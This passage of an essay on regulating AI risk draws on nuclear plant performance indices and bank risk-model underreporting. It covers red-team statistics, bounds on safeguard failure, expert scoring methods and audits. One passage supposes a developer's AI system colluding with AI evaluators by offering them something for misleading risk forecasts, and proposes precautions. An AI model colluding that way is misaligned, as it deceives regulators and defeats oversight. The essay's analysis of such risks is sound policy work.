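Each plant also has to write a basis document recording the assumptions and data behind its index. Under NEI's draft rules, the document covers the boundaries of each system, the plant's method for counting starts, the version and date of its risk model, the core damage frequency, and the probability and importance of every monitored failure. An inspector can then see whether an importance value has changed and ask why.

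The draft also sets a default for doubtful importance values. If an unresolved problem could change a value by more than a factor of three, the plant must use three times the median for comparable plants until it fixes the problem. In the example, if the median equals the pump's original importance, the system turns white after two failures instead of five. This gives most plants a good reason to fix the problem, but a plant whose true value is more than three times the median would do better to leave it unresolved.

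NRC added a "backstop" that doesn't depend on importance. It turns a system white once failures pass a maximum number, whatever the index. Suppose a plant's model understated the pump's importance 20-fold, the same factor by which the developer in the running example would have to cut its estimate. Without the backstop, the pump could fail on all 50 starts and the formula would still give green. A "frontstop" does the opposite, capping the effect of the most important single failure so that one piece of bad luck doesn't turn a system white. The backstop ensures that a very unreliable pump attracts attention, but it doesn't correct the importance value or measure how much risk the failures added.

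### What the pilot showed

Before adopting the index, NRC tried it at 20 reactors, which collected data from September 2002 to February 2003. NRC staff and contractors then repeated the calculations, and NRC published the results in 2005 in *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results*.

They found errors in the observable part first. Some plants had counted the same failure or start more than once, and most corrected this by the final submission in March 2003. Several had submitted baselines for total time out of service that were lower than the time out of service for unplanned repairs alone, which is impossible. The industry's table of normal failure rates was supposed to represent actual performance in 1995–1997 but did not, so NRC replaced it. These errors don't suggest dishonesty, but they do suggest that a regulator should expect counting mistakes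 in AI developers' first submissions, because the events those developers must count are much harder to define than a pump that doesn't start.

To check the unobservable part of the plants' risk models, the NRC compared the models with its own. The core damage frequencies were mostly within a factor of two to three of each other. The importance values of individual components, which the index uses, disagreed much more. A regulator that compared only core damage frequencies would have missed these larger disagreements.

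NRC's staff then examined the differences and revised their own models. On average, the importance values from the revised models were within a factor of two of those from the plants' 11 distinct models. Index values large enough to matter generally agreed within a factor of three, and the colours were comparable. Only three issues could still have had a large effect. Most of the big discrepancies came from basic assumptions, such as how many pumps a system needs to work or how often an accident begins. Twofold or threefold differences in a single component's failure probability mattered much less.

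The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The average for each plant was a geometric mean over its components, so one importance that was ten times too low would cancel out another that was ten times too high. NRC had also changed its models after seeing where they differed from the plants' models. At the Braidwood 1 reactor, NRC's own modelling guidelines didn't allow some of these changes. The plants may have been right on those points, but once NRC had adjusted its models to agree with theirs, the two were no longer independent estimates. Neither model had been tested against actual core damage.

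NRC also examined all 77 component failures from the pilot and compared the new index with its older indicator and with separate inspection findings. It concluded that the index was better at identifying the failures that mattered for risk. NRC and the industry went ahead with the index, and according to NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), plants were still reporting quarterly and maintaining basis documents seven years after it started. The guideline lists several pages of changes from the previous edition, including new definitions of when a diesel generator has failed to run and when it counts as available, so even counting failed generators required regular rulings on what to count.

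### Events that came close to an accident

For more serious events, NRC has another check, the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which it set up in 1979. Analysts enter the event into NRC's model of the plant. They treat whatever failed in the event as failed and give everything else its usual failure probability, even if it worked on the day. The model then gives the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that an event like this would have ended in an accident.

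Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the grid and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. The second generator works, so the core isn't damaged. If the second generator fails in 2% of cases where the first has failed, and staff can't restore power in time in 10% of cases where both have failed, the conditional probability of core damage is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002.

NRC calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. When equipment was broken or degraded but caused no incident, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the period it lasted. In 2002, for example, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. NRC put the added probability of core damage at about 0.006.

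The programme's early results were far worse than the risk models of the time predicted. In 1982, Minarick and Kukielka analysed 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979, a period that included the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They estimated a core damage frequency of between 0.0017 and 0.0045 per reactor-year. That was 34 to 90 times the estimate of about 0.00005 in the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full risk model of American reactors. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations replied that the precursor estimate was about 30 times too high. Both sides were looking at the same events, so they disagreed largely about how likely the safeguards that worked had been to fail, which nobody had observed.

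A later comparison with plants' own risk models was more useful, because it concerned their structure. NRC staff found that most precursors matched combinations of failures already in the plant's model, but roughly a quarter to a third involved a starting event or a type of failure that the model didn't explicitly include. If those precursors were as dangerous on average as the others, the missing paths made the models' headline estimates too low by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5. Few other industries have measured this leak term, the risk from paths that nobody modelled.

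The precursor programme has a clear advantage over the performance index because NRC calculates the conditional probabilities itself, though a plant's operator can dispute the result. NRC still needs a model for every step in the chain that didn't happen, so the regulator estimates those steps instead of the firm, but they remain unobservable.

Even the whole industry's record is too short to verify the last step. American reactors have operated for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core damage accident. If the true rate were one accident per 1,500 reactor-years, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. That rate is more than 30 times the 0.00002 in the example above.

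An AI regulator would have far less data than NRC. The United States has about 100 power reactors, many of which use similar pumps and generators, so a failure at one plant is evidence about the others. Plants test their standby equipment on a regular schedule and keep it for decades, which makes a three-year average meaningful. A frontier developer may replace its model and safeguards several times in three years, and only a handful of such developers could supply a baseline. Attackers, unlike pumps, also adapt to get past inspections. NRC's methods for checking a risk model on paper, such as comparing it with similar models and recording every assumption, are easier to copy than its statistics.

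### Which numbers a bank supplies

A lower risk estimate can save a bank money. A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, mostly its shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. Under Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, nearly all loans to companies required the same amount of capital per euro lent. Basel II, which Germany and other countries introduced in 2007, let large banks use their own risk models instead, under the internal ratings-based approach. The higher a loan's estimated risk, the more capital the bank needs.

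The model is a short chain. For one loan over one year,

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

A borrower defaults when it fails to meet its obligations. Loss given default is the share of the money owed that the bank never recovers, and exposure at default is the amount owed at the time. A €10 million loan with a 1% chance of default and a 45% loss given default has an expected loss of €45,000 a year. The formula for the capital requirement uses the same inputs but is more complicated, because capital has to cover unusually bad years.

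Banks and regulators can check some of these inputs much more often than others. Suppose a bank lends to 10,000 companies with an average default probability of 0.38%. Each year, the bank gets data on the default probability from all 10,000 companies, but data on the loss given default from only the 38 or so that default, and it may need several years to find out how much it can recover from each. The capital requirement is proportional to the loss given default, so a bank that halved its estimate of that loss would halve the capital it needs for these loans.

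Basel II offered two versions of the approach. In the foundation version, the bank estimates only the probability of default, and the supervisor sets the loss given default, at 45% for an ordinary unsecured company loan. In the advanced version, the bank estimates both, as well as the exposure. Under the foundation version, the bank therefore estimates the number that can be checked against outcomes most often, while the supervisor sets the one the bank could most easily skew in its own favor.

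| Input | How often it resolves | Foundation version | Advanced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | Every year, for every borrower | Bank | Bank |
| Loss given default | Only after a default, often years later | Supervisor | Bank |
| Exposure at default | Only after a default | Supervisor | Bank |

### How far banks shaded a number that supervisors could check

If frequent outcomes are enough to keep a firm's risk estimates honest, the default probabilities that banks report should be fairly honest. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested this with German data up to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted the internal ratings approach. Supervisors approved these banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's capital requirement depended on its default estimates for some loans but not for others.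 The bank had to report estimates for both.

Many companies also borrowed from more than one of these banks. A default probability describes the company, not the loan, so two banks lending to the same company in the same year should estimate about the same probability. Behn and colleagues found that estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement. This reduced the capital required for a loan to a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

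Actual defaults confirmed that the lower figures were underestimates. If banks had used real default rates in place of their estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, or 76% more than they had to hold. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues reported that the estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. Estimates for loans still under the old rules showed no such bias.

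The banks may well have known they were understating the risk, since they reported loans under the new approach as safer but charged higher interest on them. The bias was also largest where banks gained the most from it, for instance at banks that were short of capital. The gap between required capital and actual losses was wider under the advanced version, where banks chose more of the inputs.

Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. One of their results suggests that the incentive affected how banks built and used their models, not just the figures they reported. When a portfolio moved to the new approach, banks did not significantly change their estimates for existing borrowers, so an auditor who searched for figures that someone had lowered would have found little. The errors were concentrated in new lending. Compared with estimates for loans made in the year before the reform,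 those for loans made in the year after it were too low by an additional 0.8 percentage points or so in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010.

The bias lasted for the whole period, although the rules required banks to validate their models every year and adjust them if defaults didn't match. One reason may be that a bias of this size takes a long time to detect, even with plentiful data. Suppose the bank with 10,000 borrowers reports a default probability of 0.285% instead of 0.38%. It then forecasts 28.5 defaults and sees 38. Even if the forecast were correct and companies defaulted independently, 38 or more would default about 5% of the time. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so the bank can plausibly blame a bad year.

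*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, by Plosser and Santos (2014), found a similar pattern in the United States without waiting for defaults. It used syndicated loans, which are large loans that several banks share, and compared the default probabilities that different banks reported for the same loan in the same quarter. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities than the other banks in the syndicate. The difference between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach one percentage point, which could change the capital requirement for a typical loan by a third.

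To check whether the weaker banks were simply more optimistic, Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself over time, and found that its estimates still moved with its capital. The effect was stronger for privately owned borrowers, about which outsiders know less, and for loans that made up more of the bank's portfolio. Estimates from banks with little capital were also worse at predicting the loans' interest rates, so they seem to have been less informative as well as lower.

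This method shows only which banks' estimates are low compared with others', so it can miss optimism shared by the whole group. Plosser and Santos warn that the comparison can also change what banks report, because a bank may report what it expects the others to report. They also note that American rules specified no penalty for a model that performed badly. This suggests that making a number observable doesn't keep firms honest about it if they face no consequences when it is wrong.

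### A number with a penalty attached

Under the Basel rules, a bank reports the value at risk of its trading portfolio, which at the usual 99% level is a daily loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors count the days when the loss was larger, called exceptions, and raise the bank's capital requirement if there were too many over the past year. This is much closer to the proposed scoring of AI developers, because the forecast can be checked every day and a bad record costs the bank money.

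*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), examined 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. With 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate forecast should produce 0.63 exceptions on average. The banks averaged 0.54, which is close to that, but the number changed greatly over the period.

| Period | Exceptions per bank per quarter | Expected if forecasts were accurate |
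|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 | 0.63 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

Banks overstated their risk in calm years and understated it during the financial crisis. Some of the understatement was surely an honest failure to foresee the crisis. To separate honest mistakes from deliberate understatement, Begley and colleagues compared banks in the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, an increase of about twice the average number. A bank gains more from a low risk estimate when its capital is low, because raising money from shareholders is expensive then.

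The study also used a sudden increase in the penalty. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year is in the green zone, one with five to nine is in the yellow zone, and one with ten or more is in the red zone. Moving from green to yellow brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement, so a bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth. Once it has five, much of the penalty already applies, and it has less reason to be careful. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Model quality is unlikely to differ that sharply between banks with four exceptions and banks with five, so this is probably the study's best evidence that incentives were responsible.

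A calculation shows why the penalty was weak. The bank's requirement is a multiple of its reported value at risk, and the multiple rises from three in the green zone to at most four. Suppose the bank's honest estimate is €100 million, so the requirement is €300 million. If it reports €75 million instead, it needs only €225 million at first. If daily results follow a bell curve, it will then have about ten exceptions a year, and its multiple will rise to four. Its requirement becomes 4 × €75 million = €300 million, the same as with an honest report. The maximum penalty therefore removes the bank's advantage but doesn't punish it for the period when its requirement was too low. A bank that reported €50 million would need only €200 million even with the highest multiple, unless the supervisor stopped it from using the model.

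This result is encouraging for the proposal in one respect, because a larger penalty could have changed the banks' decision, and 250 trading days a year gave the supervisor enough data to impose one. But the result also shows that the timing of the penalty matters. The banks seem to have accepted a higher capital requirement later in return for a lower one when they needed it most. An AI developer racing to release a model before a competitor could make the same choice.

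Banks can also shade their risk estimates without using a false input. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova compared how banks calculate value at risk, including how they simulate market movements and how many years of past data they use. Banks with low equity capital chose less conservative methods. Each method may be defensible by itself, and the NRC faced the same problem with importance values.

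### What the 2017 reforms took away

In December 2017 the Basel Committee, the international group of supervisors that writes these rules, completed a reform that limited banks' freedom to choose their own risk estimates. Two banks could report very different risks for the same assets, and investors had lost confidence in the results. The Committee also concluded that banks would never have enough data to model the risk of some kinds of loan reliably.

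Large companies are the clearest case. A bank with 500 such borrowers, each with a 0.1% annual probability of default, will see one default every two years on average, so it may need decades to learn what it typically recovers. The Committee therefore withdrew the advanced version for loans to financial institutions and to companies with annual revenue above €500 million. Banks can still estimate the default probability of these borrowers, but the supervisor sets the loss given default. The Committee lowered the supervisor's value from 45% to 40% for ordinary unsecured loans to non-financial companies. It also banned banks' own models for investments in shares.

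The reform also set minimum values, or floors. A bank can't report a default probability below 0.05% for a company. Where it still estimates the loss given default, the estimate can't be below 25% for an unsecured company loan. The bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine its capital requirement, also can't fall below 72.5% of what the supervisor's standard method would give.

The overall floor limits how much a bank can gain by understating its risk. If the standard method gives €100 billion, the floor is €72.5 billion. A bank whose honest models give €80 billion can then lower its figure by at most €7.5 billion. A bank whose honest figure is €60 billion gains nothing by understating it, because it must use €72.5 billion anyway. That bank also gets no benefit from holding safer loans than the floor implies, so the rule gives up some accuracy to limit the damage from false reports.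 Behn and colleagues see their results as support for limits of this kind, though they don't weigh the drawbacks of model-based rules against benefits such as increased lending.

Countries have been slow to apply the reform. The Committee planned to start in 2022 and phase in the overall floor by 2027, but postponed both dates by a year because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The European Union began applying the credit rules in January 2025. Its floor started at 50% and will reach 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary relief until the end of 2032. Britain plans to start in January 2027. American regulators proposed in 2023 to stop using banks' credit-risk models for capital requirements, but began rewriting the proposal after the industry objected strongly. It is therefore too early to judge whether the floors have made banks' estimates more accurate.

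The evidence from banks does not transfer directly to AI developers. Bank supervisors had millions of loans, default records from earlier recessions, and many borrowers whom several banks had rated at the same time. No two AI developers estimate the failure probability of the same safeguard, and the safeguard may not exist next year. A bank also saves a little capital with each small reduction in its risk estimate, so it benefits from a bias of 22% to 29%. A developer whose honest estimate is 20 times the limit gains nothing from a reduction of that size, and would have to either report that it exceeds the limit or understate the risk by much more.

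The banks' figures can't predict how far a developer would understate the probability at the last step of its risk model. But they make it hard to argue that a large, closely supervised company would report honestly just because outsiders can eventually check the number. German banks understated default probabilities even though defaults among thousands of borrowers tested those estimates every year, and supervisors took years to respond. For loans to large companies, the Basel Committee stopped accepting the banks' estimates of the loss given default rather than trying to improve them.

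## Dealing with the parts that cannot be scored

An AI regulator could set the value for the last link of a developer's chain itself, as bank supervisors now do with loss given default for large companies. But it shouldn't do this for every link with few cases, because testers can create extra cases for some of those links.

### Crediting only what trials support

Suppose testers try to beat a safeguard n times and never succeed. If its failure probability is p and the tries are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

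p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up. A regulator could refuse to accept a failure probability below this bound for any safeguard. The last column of the table shows the running example with this rule applied to the second safeguard and everything else unchanged.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure probability | Headline estimate (a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.019 |
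| 10 | 0.26 | 0.0052 |
| 60 | 0.049 | 0.00097 |
| 600 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

A developer that wants to claim a failure rate of 0.005 for the second safeguard, and so reach the regulator's limit, needs about 600 trials without a failure. Real attacks supply only ten trials a year. Even if the filter stopped all ten, the regulator would assign it a failure rate of 0.26, and the headline estimate would be 52 times the limit. The developer would have to get the remaining trials from testers, using requests that had already got past the first safeguard. A filter that actually fails 10% of the time has practically no chance of stopping 600 such requests in a row.

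Honest developers can easily fail this rule. A filter that fails exactly 0.5% of the time would have only a 5% chance of getting through the 600 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a failure probability below 0.04%. A larger test is fairer because it can allow for a few failures. For example, two failures in 1,260 trials also give an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure probability.

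The rule is useless for the last link. If there is one dangerous answer a year and none leads to catastrophe, the upper bound after the first year is 0.95, and it would take about 1,500 years to support the developer's figure of 0.002.

It can also be hard to tell how many independent trials a result represents. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, and Anthropic's was a count of tasks that the model could each try 30 times. Neither number can be used directly in a formula that assumes independent trials. If a developer tests 20 requests 30 times each, the 600 results may provide little more information than 20 independent trials, which support a bound of only 0.14. Unless the developer also gives the number of trials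 and says how it rounded, a published "0%" may not mean that the event never occurred.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a regulator's mind. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is more than large enough to test for a failure rate of 1%, which takes 299 prompts at the 95% confidence level. But 520 clean results barely help to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because they are 77% as likely at the first rate as at the second.

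Kaur finds that better attackers help more than extra prompts. Suppose a team of attackers would beat a bad safeguard 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. One failure by this team is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%. But if the team would beat good and bad safeguards equally often, its failure provides no information. A regulator should therefore test its red team on safeguards of known quality before relying on the team's results.

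Trials can also give an idea of how much the model leaves out. A standard estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, divides the number of kinds of failure that testers have seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 40 attacks got through and 8 of them each used a route that no other attack used, the chance that the next one will use a new route is about 8/40, or 20%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this kind of probability that remains valid whenever testers stop. This matters because a developer might stop testing when its record looks best.

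### Adding earlier evidence cautiously

The 3/n rule ignores everything the regulator knew about the safeguard before the test. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the classical 95% confidence level means only that a system worse than the developer's claim would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true.

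Engineers who assess safety-critical software can use earlier evidence through a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate before testing begins. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and assumes the worst about everything else. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) starts from an engineering goal and the assessor's confidence, before any road tests, that the car meets it.

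Suppose an assessor has studied the design of the second safeguard and is 70% confident that it fails at most 0.1% of the time. The developer claims 0.5%. The assumption least favourable to the developer puts the 70% at exactly 0.1% and the other 30% just above 0.5%. After n clean trials, the confidence that the claim is true is then at least

0.7 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.7 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.3 × 0.995ⁿ)

Confidence reaches 95% after 523 trials. It would take 187 trials if the initial confidence were 90%, and 734 if it were 50%. The developer therefore has a strong incentive to set the initial figure high, so someone else should choose it.

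The assessor also has to start with a belief stronger than the claim. If the assessor were only 70% confident that the safeguard fails at most 0.5% of the time, the worst case would put 70% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 0.5% and the other 30% on a rate just above it. No number of clean trials could distinguish the two rates, so the confidence would stay at 70%.

The worst-case assumptions depend on the question. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the lowest probability that a system will get through its next m uses without failing. The least favourable assumptions for that question differ from those for an upper bound on the failure rate, so a developer can't use one "conservative" set of assumptions for every claim in its submission. Salako and Muhammad also point to earlier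 results in which a small correlation between tests made a large difference. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to correlated tests.

Cautious assessment methods can require much more testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compared several ways of showing that self-driving cars cause few deaths. In an example with 43 fatalities during testing, the conservative method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the others. A frontier developer that replaces its model every few months might never finish a test that long.

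### Letting the regulator set the number

If nobody can run trials of a link, the regulator can choose its value or set a floor under the developer's figure. Suppose the regulator sets the last link at 0.002. A developer then gains nothing by reporting 0.0001, since the headline estimate stays at 0.002 a year. To reach the limit, the developer has to cut dangerous answers from one a year to 0.05, and reviewers and testers can check much of that improvement.

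Developers could report a figure above the floor, but few would, because reporting the floor itself would lower their headline estimate. With a floor of 0.001, for example, a developer that believed the figure was 0.002 could halve its headline estimate by reporting 0.001.

The floor also has to apply to the untested part of the chain as a whole. If the regulator required at least 0.1 for each untested stage, a developer could split the last link into four stages, give each one 0.1, and report 0.0001 for the whole link.

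An obvious objection is that the regulator doesn't know the right number either. If the true value of the last link is 0.02, a developer with a calculated risk of 0.0001 will have an actual risk of 0.001. If the true value is 0.00002, the regulator will refuse models whose actual risk is a hundredth of what it calculates. The regulator's error would also shift every developer's estimate in the same direction, whereas honest errors in developers' own estimates might partly cancel out.

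A fixed value also leaves out what the developer knows. For example, the developer may have learned that its model's dangerous answers usually contain a mistake that would ruin the weapon. Worse, the developer has no reason to improve anything the fixed value covers. An emergency plan that stopped half of all attacks in preparation would halve the real risk but leave the headline estimate unchanged.

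American nuclear insurance had this problem. The government charged plants for covering their liability, and it set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. Trout (2024) observes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that this can't have encouraged operators to take more care, except in choosing the plant's size. An AI regulator could avoid this by publishing a list of discounts that developers can earn with evidence. For example, it might reduce the fixed value for the last link if outside observers had seen the emergency plan work in exercises.

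### Asking people other than the developer

A regulator that doesn't trust the developer's figure or its own can ask outsiders for one. Suppose three independent evaluators put the probability of the last link at 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 a year. The median, 0.003, is the headline estimate, and the spread shows how uncertain it is. The evaluators could be human experts or, as Abaluck proposes, AI models with inside access.

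Abaluck worries that a developer's AI system might collude with the evaluators, for instance by offering them something for a misleading forecast. He would use several evaluators from different sources and keep developers from knowing which ones are used. The evaluators would run in secure environments without outbound network access and release only their probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator. These precautions make collusion harder, but they don't prevent the evaluators from independently making the same mistake. If the evaluators are all built on similar language models, they may share the developer's blind spots.

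Human experts need a reason to think hard and answer honestly, but nobody can pay them according to the outcome of the last link in a risk model. Economists and psychologists have developed ways to score each person's answers by comparing them with other people's answers instead.

#### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec published this method in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. If x is the share of experts who give an answer, and y is the geometric average of the predictions for that share, the answer earns

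ln(x / y)

The experts also receive a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

Suppose the regulator asks 100 experts whether the last link is above 0.001. Forty answer yes and predict that 35% of the group will agree with them. Sixty answer no and predict that 18% will answer yes. The geometric mean of the predictions is 23.5% for "yes" and 74.7% for "no", so "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.235) = 0.53 and "no" scores ln(0.60/0.747) = −0.22. "Yes" scores higher, despite being the minority answer, because it is more common than the experts predicted.

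If the scoring rewards answers that are more common than the group predicts, an expert who believes the answer is no still expects to score higher by saying no. That expert expects only 18% to say yes, and so expects "yes" to score about −0.12 and "no" about 0.04. People tend to treat their own view as evidence about what others think, so each expects their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts.

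Trout would use the truth serum to price a compulsory government insurance programme for AI disasters. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used and a yearly survey of experts about the risk. Developers would also take the survey, so they could reveal what their private knowledge implies about the risk without handing over trade secrets.

Developers would also want to keep their own fees down. Trout suggests either offering a very large reward for honest answers or leaving out a developer's answer when the government calculates that developer's fee. Leaving it out removes the incentive to understate the risk, but a developer could then raise its competitors' fees by exaggerating. Trout would also make sure that independent experts far outnumber developers, fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. Participants couldn't survey other experts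 shortly beforehand, because their predictions have to come from their own knowledge.

Honesty is the best strategy only for an expert who believes most of the others will be honest. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Even when it works perfectly, it reveals what experts believe, which may be wrong.

#### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler method. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and get near the truth can best predict its median by looking for the truth.

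For the last link, the regulator should measure closeness on a logarithmic scale, because squared distance, which the Brier rule also uses, barely distinguishes a probability of 0.0001 from one of 0.002.

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people made forecasts for the end of the month about Covid-19, the weather, shares and oil prices. The researchers promised one group prizes for accuracy, measured by the Brier rule. A second group, the reciprocal group, competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the third group. The gap between the first two could easily be chance (p = 0.40). On a second measure, which used each person's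 whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03).

This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people just as well as scoring against real outcomes can, at least for familiar questions about the next few weeks. Those forecasters could look up recent prices and case numbers. A panel that had to estimate how often a dangerous answer leads to mass death would have no comparable data.

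The second test was closer to that problem. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters each estimated how many American lives 13 policies against Covid-19 would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They also forecast total deaths without any new policy, and the reported deaths revealed an error they shared. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the United States reported almost 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and the country had already reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. For the last link, a regulator could see that the teams agreed but would never have a true figure to check their forecasts against.

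Most forecasters seem to have been honest. In an anonymous survey, 12 of 19 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference at about 15%.

Karger and colleagues discuss other weaknesses of the method. If everyone lazily answers zero, their answers all match and they all get paid. To prevent this, the forecasters need to know that at least one participant will do the work properly. Two friends on different teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers would have to keep the membership secret or use more than two teams.

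Private knowledge is a harder problem, because a forecaster who knows something that the other team doesn't has a reason to ignore it. Karger and colleagues would use large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that none of them will. Large teams don't solve the problem for trade secrets, though. If only the developer knows how well its emergency plan works, the panel will leave that out unless the regulator shows everyone the evidence.

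Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nevertheless recommend the method for risks to human survival. They call it a "silver standard", useful where real outcomes come too late, and warn that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, are more sceptical. They point out that later forecasters can simply start from a panel's published median. If the regulator announced 0.003 this year, a figure near 0.003 next year would be weak confirmation.

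### Auditing a sample in depth

Outsiders can't replace the developer as the source of figures that depend mostly on knowledge inside the company. The regulator can leave those figures to the developer but investigate some of them thoroughly. It should choose which ones at random, after the developer has submitted them all, so that the developer has to prepare evidence for every figure.

Auditors can't show that an estimate of 0.0001 is false, so they would have to ask whether the developer had good grounds for it. They could read earlier drafts, interview the people who produced the estimate, and commission a test of one stage, such as a surprise exercise of the emergency plan. The developer should also have to list every expert it consulted. Otherwise it could consult ten experts and report only the three lowest estimates.

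Suppose a developer submits nine chains, each with one untested link, and the regulator audits three of these links at random. If an audit exposes an unsupported figure half the time, a developer that gives an unsupported figure for one link has a 1 in 6 chance of being caught. A penalty of six times the gain is enough to deter it. If the developer does this for all nine links, the chance of being caught rises to 7 in 8.

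Withdrawing approval would not be a sufficient penalty, because a developer that could never have won approval honestly would lose only what it wasn't entitled to and would keep its earlier profits. The regulator would need to add a fine or a period in which the developer can't reapply. Where risk is concentrated in one or two chains, the regulator should audit those every year instead of leaving their selection to chance.

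Thorough audits are slow and expensive. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that confidence in a main claim depends on confidence in all the arguments and evidence supporting it. In one of its examples, the claim that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk depends on the claims that it wouldn't help with conventional attacks and that it wouldn't enable new ones. An auditor who is 90% sure of each of these two claims is only 81% sure of both if the doubts are independent, and each may depend on many more claims.

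An audit is better at catching a developer that made up a number than one that is sincerely wrong. A company that consulted widely, kept every draft and arrived at an estimate of 0.0001 through a shared mistake would pass.

### Giving up the headline estimate

If none of these methods gives a trustworthy value for the last link, the regulator could stop calculating a total and use the model only to decide which precursors to watch and when to act. For example, it could require a developer to investigate if 18 or more attempts got past the first safeguard in a year. With 200 attempts a year and a true failure probability of 0.05, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 1% of years. If the failure probability doubled, the rule would trigger one in about 70% of years.

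Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose continuous monitoring. Their system compares an AI system's behaviour with predictions and infers how much the data, hardware or models may have contributed to any differences. It does not observe the total risk directly.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the strongest argument for abandoning the total. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a probability of AI catastrophe can't provide one. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there is no comparable record for human extinction by AI. Astronomers can use physics and data on thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones should occur, but no similar theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a 2022 tournament,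 the median AI expert put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more.

A good record on other questions doesn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. It would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better under the log scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

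They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development on the basis of such numbers, and should prefer policies that help whether the risk is high or low. One reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that a policy should also have to work well if the risk is high.

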